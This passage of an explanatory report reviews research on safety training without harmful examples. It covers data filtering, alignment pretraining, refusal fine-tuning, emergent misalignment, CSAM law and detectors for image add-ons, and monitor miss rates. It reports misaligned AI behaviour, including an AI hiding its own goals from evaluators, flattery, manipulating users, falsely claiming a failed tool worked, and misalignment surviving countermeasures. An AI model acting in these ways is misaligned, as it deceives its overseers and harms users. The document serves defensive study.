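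In the final version, Maini and colleagues kept harmful passages but scattered a special warning marker through them. When the model writes, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning. The model seems to need the marker when it first learns about harm.

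### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone cause an outbreak. They made a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

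O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. These questions are easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about the same as that of the model trained on unfiltered data.

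The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

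Models trained on filtered data still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Adding training documents with false information about the subject showed no convincing benefit.

The study measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack, and the models were far less capable than leading ones. The filter also required examples of what to remove, including the documents used to compile its list of terms and the expert-labelled texts used to train its classifier. A builder who is not allowed to hold any examples of the harm therefore could not copy the method directly.

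### Does filtering remove knowledge better than tendencies?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason filtering worked for them but not for Maini and colleagues. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so a model not trained on those documents cannot easily work them out. Being abusive or agreeing to help with a crime is a tendency that doesn't require rare facts, since a model can form an insult from ordinary words.

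They present this as speculation, but some evidence supports it. When they tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues, the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A model trained on data without medical content can learn to refuse medical questions just by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This does not work for toxic messages, which consist largely of familiar words. Even for medicine, deleting individual tokens made the later refusal training easier, but deleting whole documents did not.

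The studies differ in their tests and model sizes as well as in what they filtered. One tested answers to biology questions, while the others used much smaller models and tested toxic writing or compliance with harmful requests. A cleaner test would remove both kinds of text from the same corpus and put the resulting models through the same attacks. None of these studies did this.

A coded insult doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a model trained without examples of the code cannot use it but also cannot recognise it when someone else does.

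### Text about how AI behaves

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering affects a model's tendencies by removing stories about dangerous AI from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. For example, the assistant might design its successor to follow its own goals while hiding this from evaluators.

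The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the total. They based these documents on 2,671 of the questions and kept the other questions separate.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
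|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce a tendency here, so the strict form of the explanation is wrong. Adding good examples had a much larger effect. These examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so they show both the temptation to act harmfully and the right response, as the refusal dialogues of Maini and colleagues do.

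The scores of 45% and 51% are less alarming than they look because they are close to what guessing would produce. Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would make misaligned choices 50% of the time. The scores of 9% and 6% can't be the result of guessing, but a model might achieve them by learning to pick the more responsible-sounding sentence, which isn't the same as behaving well when it has a task to complete.

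The advantage persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good-AI documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad-AI documents also did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, in which exposure to bad text made the model easier to correct.

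Adding documents about well-behaved AI only at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. This took a tenth as many documents, which makes the method much cheaper. Average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Their later training did not include the training in lengthy reasoning that leading developers now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises newer studies in which researchers trained models on documents between pretraining and later training. In some, the effects lasted through further training, but in at least one they tended to disappear after reasoning training, and the documents brought no clear improvement on realistic tasks. A builder should therefore treat such documents as an inexpensive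 addition to later safety training, not a replacement for it.

### Answers to harmful requests

Developers usually fine-tune models on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied why models so easily stop refusing. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". With harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of replies.

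Zhang and colleagues call the standard refusal an outlier because it is narrow and has little connection to the rest of what the model writes. To test this idea, they trained a model to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for new harmful prompts. The speed at which a model learns to refuse is therefore not evidence that it has learned why a request is harmful.

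They then used replies that explain what is wrong with the particular request and offer something safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on a separate test, before and after continued fine-tuning.

| Source of the harmful requests | Standard refusals: before | After | Specific explanations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| SorryBench | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
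| BeaverTails | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Specific explanations gave better results in every column, and after further fine-tuning the advantage was 16 to 19 percentage points. The study's main claim, that models retain specific explanations better, is less clearly supported. With the Do Not Answer data, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with explanations and 26 with standard refusals. The rise was clearly smaller with explanations only for BeaverTails. In all three cases, most answers were harmful by the end. Builders have good reason to write specific replies, but they still need to repeat the safety tests after every round of training.

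### Learning from harmful answers alone

Preference training normally pairs each bad answer with a good one. Duan, Yi and colleagues found that the "good" answers in common datasets are often barely better than the bad ones, and some are toxic. In *Negating Negatives* (2024), they therefore discarded the good answers and trained a model only on the harmful ones, whereas most builders have only good answers to train on.

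The obvious way to do this fails. For an answer y, let

r(y) = log(probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the original model).

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, minimises

−log σ(β·r(good) − β·r(bad)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive number that the builder chooses. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. Without the good answer, it becomes

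log(1 + (new probability of bad / original probability of bad)^β).

With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start. It falls to 0.10 when the harmful answer becomes ten times less likely, and to 0.01 when it becomes a hundred times less likely. Training can keep lowering the loss, but the formula doesn't determine which answers replace the harmful one, so they could be nonsense.

Duan and colleagues fill the gap with answers that the model writes itself. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, minimises

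−log σ(β·(average r of the model's own answers) − α·r(bad)),

where α is a second setting. The model's own answers act as an anchor, because training now rewards it for keeping them likely. Averaging over several answers also limits the damage if one of them is harmful. (The full method uses different earlier versions of the model as the "original" in the two terms.)

The method was tested on Alpaca-7B, using a separate model to score harmfulness (lower is better). The score was 1.36 at the start and −1.02 after ordinary preference training on human-labelled pairs. Ordinary training with the good answers replaced by the model's own brought it to −2.97, and the new method brought it to −4.27. About 60% of the gain over ordinary preference training therefore came from replacing the unreliable "good" answers, and the rest from the new formula. The model also became less helpful, with its score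 on a similar measure of helpfulness falling from −11.86 to −13.17.

Harmful samples are enough here only because the model can already write mostly acceptable answers. Duan and colleagues also gave it moral instructions as it produced the anchors. A dosing policy that has not yet learned any safe doses has no similar ability to rely on.

### Penalised text can reappear

Training a model to assign a text lower probability does not erase the text from the model. The model may have to store some information about a particular sentence to avoid it, and later training might cause the model to reveal that information.

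A 2023 experiment tested this with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The secrets were artificial passwords, each a sequence of 16 tokens from an alphabet of 26. In preference training, the model learned to avoid 2,560 of them. Further training taught it to produce 95% of these when the prompt began with "reverse", while still penalising all of them under the normal prompt. The model was never trained to produce the other 128.

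After the word "reverse", those 128 also became more likely. On average, the model gave each correct token a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected from guessing. The result held over eight runs and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect was far too small to reveal a password. With a 13% advantage on each of 16 tokens, the model is about seven times as likely as a random guess to produce the whole password, but a random guess succeeds less than once in 10²² attempts. The experiment also repeated each penalised password 60 times, worked only with some models, and required half of the network to stay fixed. It shows that penalised text can influence later output, but it does not show that ordinary preference training leaks secrets.

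The precaution takes little effort, however. If a harmful answer contains a real person's address, the builder can replace the address with a placeholder before penalising the answer, and the model can still learn that publishing addresses is wrong.

### Narrow harm that spreads

Fine-tuning a model to imitate harmful answers has a less predictable effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from simply losing the habit of refusing, because the bad behaviour spreads far beyond the subject of the training data.

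Nobody has settled why it happens. The training may strengthen a villainous character the model learned in pretraining, or the model may infer a harmful intention behind the examples. Some researchers attribute it to the training process itself. Researchers have used such different models and data that they cannot yet decide between these explanations.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this wider misbehaviour consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models tended to be more affected. The models usually learned the narrow task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. A lower learning rate (smaller changes at each step) removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour, and is an option when a builder cannot inspect the model during training.

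*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* concludes that emergent misalignment is preventable, but other findings suggest that a model can appear cured when it is not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three countermeasures:

- mixing the harmful examples with many harmless ones;
- fine-tuning afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model should learn to produce it only on request.

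All three countermeasures reduced the misbehaviour in standard tests, but it could return when a prompt resembled the original harmful data. For instance, a chatbot with a few hateful messages in its fine-tuning data might behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when a prompt has the same layout as that dataset. A builder who has used any of these countermeasures should therefore also test the model with prompts that look like the harmful training data.

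Early stopping may not reliably remove misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix result from the 12-model study, in which stopping early removed it from one model but only suppressed it in another. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also did not prevent misalignment, since all four kinds of model that Tice and colleagues trained became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning.

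The simplest protection for most builders is never to fine-tune a deployed model to imitate harmful answers. If the messaging service wants a model to write variations of the new insult, it should fine-tune a separate copy, use that copy only to produce training data for the filter, and then delete it.

The table gives a recommendation for each kind of harmful material. "Keep" assumes that the builder may lawfully hold it and obtained it acceptably.

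| Kind of harm | Stage | Keep or remove | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dangerous knowledge | Pretraining | Remove | Fairly strong for factual questions in mid-sized models; does not cover information supplied in the prompt |
| Hateful or toxic text | Pretraining | Keep a limited amount, rewritten or labelled, if the builder controls how people use the model; otherwise remove most of it | Moderate to weak: small models and partly conflicting results |
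| Stories about badly behaved AI | Pretraining | Removal is optional; add stories about well-behaved AI | Moderate on two-choice questions, weak for realistic tasks |
| Harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Keep, with a specific safe reply to each | Moderate: better on three datasets, but later training still undid most of the safety |
| Harmful answers for the model to imitate | Fine-tuning | Remove, or confine to a copy that nobody deploys | Strong that the harm can spread, though not in every model; weak that countermeasures remove it |
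| Harmful answers for the model to avoid | Preference training | Keep, with acceptable answers as an anchor | Moderate: good results on automatic scores, with some loss of helpfulness |
| Private details inside those answers | Preference training | Remove | Weak: one artificial experiment with a tiny effect, but removal costs little |
| CSAM | Every stage | Remove, and follow the legal duties on reporting it | The law decides this, so no experiment is needed |

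## Test for harm that may not be produced

An image model may be able to produce CSAM even if all CSAM was removed from its training data, because it may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. For most other harms, a developer would test the model by requesting the harmful output and counting how often the model produced it. With CSAM, every successful request would create an illegal image, so the test could itself be a crime.

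The need for such tests is growing. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports a 26,385% increase over the previous year, which implies a total of 13 in 2024.

### British law before and after 2026

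The law of England and Wales already covered AI-generated child sexual abuse images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that photorealistic images count as "pseudo-photographs" under a 1978 Act, and that a 2009 Act covers some drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images. A developer therefore could not make a test legally safe by asking the model for a cartoon. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government accepted that this liability prevented developers from carrying out safety tests. The authorities could only remove images after someone had made and shared them.

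Offenders adapt ordinary image models to produce abuse images, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the results. The law made it a crime to make or possess the images, but not to possess the adapted model.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, addresses both problems. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program, file or service made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act also allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to create a "technology testing defence" for people who test what a model can produce.

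The defence would protect only those the minister has authorised. The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, but the UK government named AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely candidates. The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. Breaking a condition can become an offence punishable by a fine. The government also promised to set up a group of experts to work out how testers should protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers.

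Authorised testers could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The minister can extend the protection to tests involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who have not consented. The protection seems not to cover a company that wants to collect abuse images to train an upload filter, because that company is not testing whether a technology can create them.

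| Provision | Effect | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Older offences | Forbid making, possessing or sharing abuse images, including AI-generated ones | In force |
| Sections 111 and 112 of the 2026 Act | Allow the minister to create the testing defence through regulations | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| The testing defence | Would protect authorised testers | Not yet operational in November 2026 |
| Image-generator offences | Forbid making, possessing or supplying models made or adapted to produce CSAM | No start date in the official text of late August 2026 |

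The defence in the new Act protects a tester only after the minister has made the regulations and authorised that particular tester. In December 2026, a developer should therefore not generate an illegal image in the belief that the Act permits it. Developers should also check whether the minister has since set a start date for the image-generator offences.

Those offences will have their own defences, including one for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity that holds a suspect model to study it might rely on that defence, but it would have to prove its purpose in court. The defence applies only to the image-generator offences, so it would not excuse producing an image with the model.

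### The United States and the European Union

American developers do not even have the prospect of a legal defence for testing whether a model can produce CSAM. Mai and colleagues found no exemption in federal or state law for approved organisations that do this testing.

US federal law covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) if it shows an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child, or is obscene. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A tester cannot know how a court would classify an image that does not exist yet. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter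 view that even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful under US law, whatever the tester intended.

Some states also restrict the tools. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee forbids tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota forbids services from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, whatever the service is for. A test of what a tool can do would be direct evidence in Minnesota, but prosecutors in Texas would still have to show what its maker intended.

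New EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). These bans give developers another reason to test their models, but a tester who made an illegal image would normally still be subject to the member state's criminal law.

### A child wearing glasses

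Researchers who cannot test the real harm usually choose a stand-in task. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used one to evaluate a defence that child-safety organisations recommend, which is to remove all pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content. A model that has never learned what a child looks like should be unable to combine the two.

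One test used a picture of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM, on the reasoning that both require a model to combine a child with something that changes the child's appearance. Such a picture is legal, and people can judge it without seeing anything disturbing.

The researchers began by comparing more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them. A training set with 100 million pictures of children would still contain 6 million of them after filtering with this method.

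They then trained image models from scratch on two public collections, with and without the filter. People rated how confident they were that each resulting picture showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a share r of attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

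1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With simple requests, the filtered models needed 9 or 12 attempts, depending on the collection, which was only a few more than the unfiltered models needed. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% to 24% per attempt. The filter made the children in the pictures look older, and raters put their average age at about 15 instead of 7 or 8. However, anyone able to modify the model could undo most of the filter's effect.

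Creţu and colleagues also wanted to know whether a perfect filter would work. They took a public image model and a cartoon character that first appeared after the developers had trained it, so the training data could not have contained the character. The model was unable to draw it at first. After further training, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. Even perfect filtering would therefore give little protection to a model whose weights are public. (O'Brien and colleagues found filtered biology knowledge harder to restore, but they tested factual questions in a language model.)

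Filtering also had side effects. On one of the two collections, it made playgrounds harder to draw, probably because most playground pictures in that collection also showed children. The filtered models drew older-looking mothers.

The experiment shows that the filter failed at its immediate purpose, because the models could still put children into new combinations. It does not show how easily these models could produce CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and their pictures show clothed children with visible faces. They could not check whether success with glasses predicts success with CSAM.

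If the filter had done better, the result would have been even harder to interpret, because a model might fail only because it draws glasses badly, which would be no protection against abuse images. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence is inadequate if a handful of attempts can defeat it, but that no particular number of attempts needed would clearly make it adequate. Offenders may be willing to wait for days and can share the cost of computing.

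### Whose photographs?

A harmless stand-in can still affect real people. Creţu and colleagues also tested whether filtering makes it harder to produce pictures of a particular child, which offenders often want. Filtering made no significant difference. For this test, they downloaded a few public photographs of three celebrity children from the children's social media profiles.

As precautions, they did not name the children or publish any of the pictures, asked only members of their own team to rate the pictures, and promised to delete the models on publication. At the time, they believed that if a photograph was posted publicly on a child's profile, the child had agreed to make it public and researchers could use it.

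They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs, which would have been better evidence of consent and paid the photographer. They write that ideally they would have asked both a child and a parent for permission, and probably used children who were not celebrities.

Asking permission seems clearly better. Agreeing to a public photograph is different from agreeing to a model that can produce new pictures of the same child, and an adult may run a celebrity child's account. Stock photographs would not fully solve this, because a child who posed for a photographer may not have agreed to such a model. Researchers who do not need a real child should use synthetic faces.

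### Assess a model without producing a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a way to assess models without looking at any output. They applied it to add-ons, which are small files that specialise an existing image model in a particular subject or style. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Websites that host add-ons receive too many for anyone to test each one by hand, even if that were legal.

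An image model normally starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture emerges. The new method, Gaussian probing, uses the same process but reads the model's internal activity instead of its output:

1. The tester loads the add-on into the image model and gives it random noise, with no description of a picture.
2. At each step, the tester records the activity at chosen layers inside the model.
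3. The tester averages these records over the steps and over many different samples of noise. The software never converts the result into a picture.
4. A simple classifier compares the averages with those of add-ons whose subject is already known.

If H(ν) is the average activity for one noise sample ν, the summary of an add-on is

(H(ν₁) + H(ν₂) + … + H(νₘ)) / m,

where m is the number of samples. An add-on that has learned a new subject changes how the model processes noise, and the classifier looks for changes that add-ons with the same subject share.

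Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried this on a legal stand-in task, distinguishing add-ons for adult pornography from add-ons for ordinary pictures. They trained 1,000 of each and compared probing with a classifier that used the add-ons' raw weights. For two of the three image models, the raw-weight classifier worked better on collections of pictures not used in training.

But the raw-weights classifier could also tell two collections of ordinary pictures apart, so it was probably recognising where the pictures came from as well as what they showed, like the text detector that could separate tweets from instructions without recognising hate. For two of the three models, probing was much worse at telling collections of the same kind apart. In another test, the researchers altered superficial features of the files without changing what the add-ons did. The raw-weights classifier's AUROC fell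 from 0.92 to 0.83, while probing's rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

The main test used add-ons specialised for CSAM. The researchers held none of these add-ons, and neither held nor generated any abuse images. Authorised organisations, which the paper does not identify, kept the illegal material. The test covered three image models, with 18 illegal add-ons for the first, 34 for the second and 74 for the third. The comparison group was about 1,000 add-ons from a public website, some for ordinary pictures and some for adult pornography.

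Probing identified every illegal add-on. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary add-ons for two of the image models and about 4% for the third. The higher rate may be because computing and security limits allowed only four noise samples per add-on, instead of 512. Probing also flagged a few of the pornographic add-ons, but some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

Of the three approaches, only this one has results on the real harm, but the samples are small. A detector that misses one illegal add-on in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. If the same few people made many of the add-ons, the samples are less informative than their size suggests. Keeping the source of the add-ons secret is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether this is the case. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as "evidence of separability under the current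 data conditions", not as proof of near-perfect detection in use.

False alarms would also be a problem on a large website. If it received 100,000 add-ons, 20 of them specialised for CSAM, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the others. Staff could not lawfully check the flagged add-ons by generating pictures, so they would need other evidence or an authorised organisation to investigate.

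A legal risk may also remain. Mai and colleagues note that American and English guidance treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. They discuss links, compressed files and model weights, not probing, but a tester should still get legal advice on whether the guidance could apply to the intermediate states that probing creates.

### Read the weights of an add-on

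Probing requires the tester to run the suspect model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that needs only the numbers in the add-on file. Descriptions written by the uploader are a poor alternative. Of 63,288 add-ons on one large website, only 21% came with detailed training records, which uploaders can falsify.

An add-on changes a model by adding tables of numbers to its existing weights. Suppose one small table has the rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). If the model feeds it the input (x, y), the table adds

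(3x + 6y, 4x + 8y) = (x + 2y) · (3, 4)

to the model's internal state. The input determines how strong the change is, but the change always lies along the direction (3, 4). Doubling every number in the table would double the strength and leave the direction the same.

Africa and colleagues reasoned that this direction should show what subject the add-on introduces. Real tables are larger and have more than one direction, so the method takes the direction in which the table has its strongest effect (the leading left singular vector). It does this for multiple layers, joins the results into one long list, and gives it to a simple classifier.

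To train the classifier, the researchers made 957 harmless add-ons on seven kinds of subject, including birds, scenes and human faces. The faces were synthetic, so no real child was involved. Each face add-on learned from a single age group, either child, youth or adult. They varied the training settings at random to stop the classifier from using them as clues.

| Test on harmless add-ons | Reading the weights (AUROC) | Gaussian probing (AUROC) |
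|---|---|---|
| Three age groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Kinds of animal and plant | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

These figures are average scores for telling each group from the rest. Using both methods together on the seven kinds of subject gave scores of 0.993 to 0.995, so each method seems to detect something the other misses. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the score fell to about 0.5, as expected.

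A detector trained on age should also have low confidence when classifying add-ons unrelated to age. Africa and colleagues tested 627 of these, and the detector placed none of them in an age group with more than 70% confidence. This is encouraging for a website where most uploads show other things. The detector's estimated probability that an add-on showed children rose steadily with the share of children in the training pictures.

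The results were weaker for add-ons whose subject is hidden in ordinary use. The average AUROC for age fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths. Africa and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many groups there are. The score for youths is therefore not far above guessing, which matters because the law protects everyone under 18.

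Nobody has shown that this method detects CSAM. All the add-ons in the study were harmless, and the presence of children is only one part of what makes an abuse image. An age detector could flag an illustrator's add-on for a children's book. A builder might combine the age detector with one for sexual content, but Africa and colleagues did not test whether the two would detect an add-on that contains both kinds of content.

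The researchers also did not test add-ons that change only the part of the model that reads the user's request. Each image model needs its own detector. The add-ons in the experiments each had one subject, whereas real ones can have several. The researchers found two more moderately effective ways to evade the detector but withheld the details. A website could use the method to decide which add-ons to investigate first, but should not treat a low score as proof that an add-on is safe.

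### Gaps that better accuracy would not close

Both detectors look for add-ons that someone has specialised. A general image model may be able to produce CSAM even though nobody designed it to, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work on such models. For now, the British testing defence would be more useful than either detector to a developer about to release a general model.

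Mai and colleagues list several other unsolved problems. Some of these researchers also worked on one of the two detectors, so they know the weaknesses well, but their list is not an independent review.

An offender can combine harmless components into a harmful system. For example, one add-on might depict a particular person and another program might edit clothing, but neither would generate abuse images by itself. Checking each file separately could miss the harmful combination. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much each component contributes.

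A detector measures what is in the model, but the law often depends on the model's purpose. British law covers things made or adapted to produce CSAM, and many general models can produce explicit images without being made or adapted for CSAM. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the generator laws in either jurisdiction, so no court has decided how much evidence of specialisation would show intent. Courts may also consider how the maker advertised the model or which requests were stored with it.

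For intimate images of adults, the person's identity also matters, because an invented adult is not a victim in the same way as a real one who has not consented. Existing detectors recognise a category of picture, but a victim may need to show that a model can produce such images of her in particular. Proving this by generating a picture would harm her again.

Researchers also lack a safe way to report weaknesses in these detectors. In computer security, researchers usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a repair before publishing. The makers of abusive models profit from the harm, so telling them would only help them avoid detection. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers to send such reports to their own team, and to publish only after everyone using the detector has installed the repair.

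### When a stand-in is valid

Researchers may not ask novices to make a biological weapon to find out whether a chatbot helps them, so a randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that use some of the same skills. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

About 5% of the people with language models (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others (roughly five). The models gave no clear advantage on this measure, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The result is also weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

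Every stand-in shares some features with the real harm and leaves others out:

| Stand-in | What it shares with the harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A child wearing glasses | Combining a child with something that changes the child's appearance | Sexual content, body poses, pictures without faces |
| Add-ons for adult pornography | Specialisation in sexual content | Children |
| Add-ons for faces of different ages | Specialisation in children | Sexual content |
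| Harmless laboratory tasks | Practical skills that a novice would need | Obtaining dangerous materials, planning and secrecy |

Whether these omissions matter depends on what the tester wants to conclude. To show that a model cannot cause the harm, the tester needs a stand-in task that the harm requires. If novices cannot do a laboratory task that every route to a weapon requires, they cannot make the weapon. But a model does not need to be able to draw glasses to produce CSAM, so a model that fails that test might still be able to produce it.

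To conclude that a model can cause the harm, the tester needs a stand-in task that is at least as difficult as the harmful one in every important respect. A novice who can grow harmless cells may still be unable to make a weapon. A high score on an easier task is therefore only a reason to investigate further. A low score is reassuring if the harm requires the tested task.

A task that is too easy or too hard can also hide a real effect, because a language model has little room to change the result if almost everyone succeeds or almost everyone fails. The full sequence in the biology trial came close to having this problem. A useful stand-in needs to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough that some people succeed without help.

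If a developer only wants to know which of two detectors is better, the stand-in has to rank them in the same order as the real harm would. Suriyakumar and colleagues' results show that this can fail. When the task was to separate pornographic from ordinary add-ons, reading the raw weights and probing performed similarly, so a developer relying on this stand-in would have had little reason to prefer probing. When the task involved CSAM, probing still separated the groups well, but the AUROC of the raw-weights classifier was between 0.68 and 0.87. The small number of illegal add-ons probably explains part of the drop.

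Stand-ins are especially poor at testing refusals. A model may refuse every request for an abuse image but still draw a child in glasses, because the second request is harmless. The stand-in shows what the model can draw, but not whether its safeguards would block an illegal image. This is probably the strongest argument for a legal testing defence, since safeguards against illegal requests are difficult to test without making such requests.

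If an authorised organisation is available, the developer can use it to check the stand-in as well as the detector. The developer should build several versions of the detector, rank them on the stand-in, and record the ranking before sending them to the organisation. The organisation runs them on the illegal material and returns only the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. If the version that ranked best on the stand-in is among the worst on the real material, the developer should stop using that stand-in to choose between detectors.

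## Estimate the risk when no failure has been seen

A builder with no harmful examples can still choose a filter's threshold. For example, the builder can score 1,000 safe messages not used in training and set the threshold just below the 20th-highest score, so that the filter flags 2% of them. If later safe messages resemble these, the false-alarm rate will stay near 2%. The miss rate could be anything, because it depends on how harmful messages would score.

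In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the miss rate can vary at one threshold. They trained a classifier on chatbot conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and set the threshold to flag 1% of the safe ones. They then tested it on kinds of failure left out of the training data.

| Kind of failure | Share caught |
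|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like those in training | 90.8% |
| The chatbot tries to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% |
| Answers to prompts written to defeat safety training | 46.3% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% |

Trust the Typical, by Ganguly and colleagues, reports false-alarm rates at 95% detection. These rates avoid this uncertainty only because harmful examples from each benchmark are used to set the threshold. Each benchmark therefore has its own threshold, whereas a deployed filter usually has only one.

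### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, it catches 950, misses 50, and raises 19,980 false alarms on the 999,000 safe prompts. Only about one flag in 22 is correct, and a person who spent a minute on each flagged prompt would need about 350 hours. If only 100 of the million prompts were harmful, the filter would catch 95 of them and raise about as many false alarms (19,998).

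The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. The builder can measure a rate this low because safe examples are plentiful. But raising the threshold to reach it also lets more harmful prompts through, and the builder can't measure how many without examples of them.

A second filter could recheck the flagged prompts. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 400 false alarms and 900 catches would remain. Two filters fitted to the same safe examples probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

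### The rule of three

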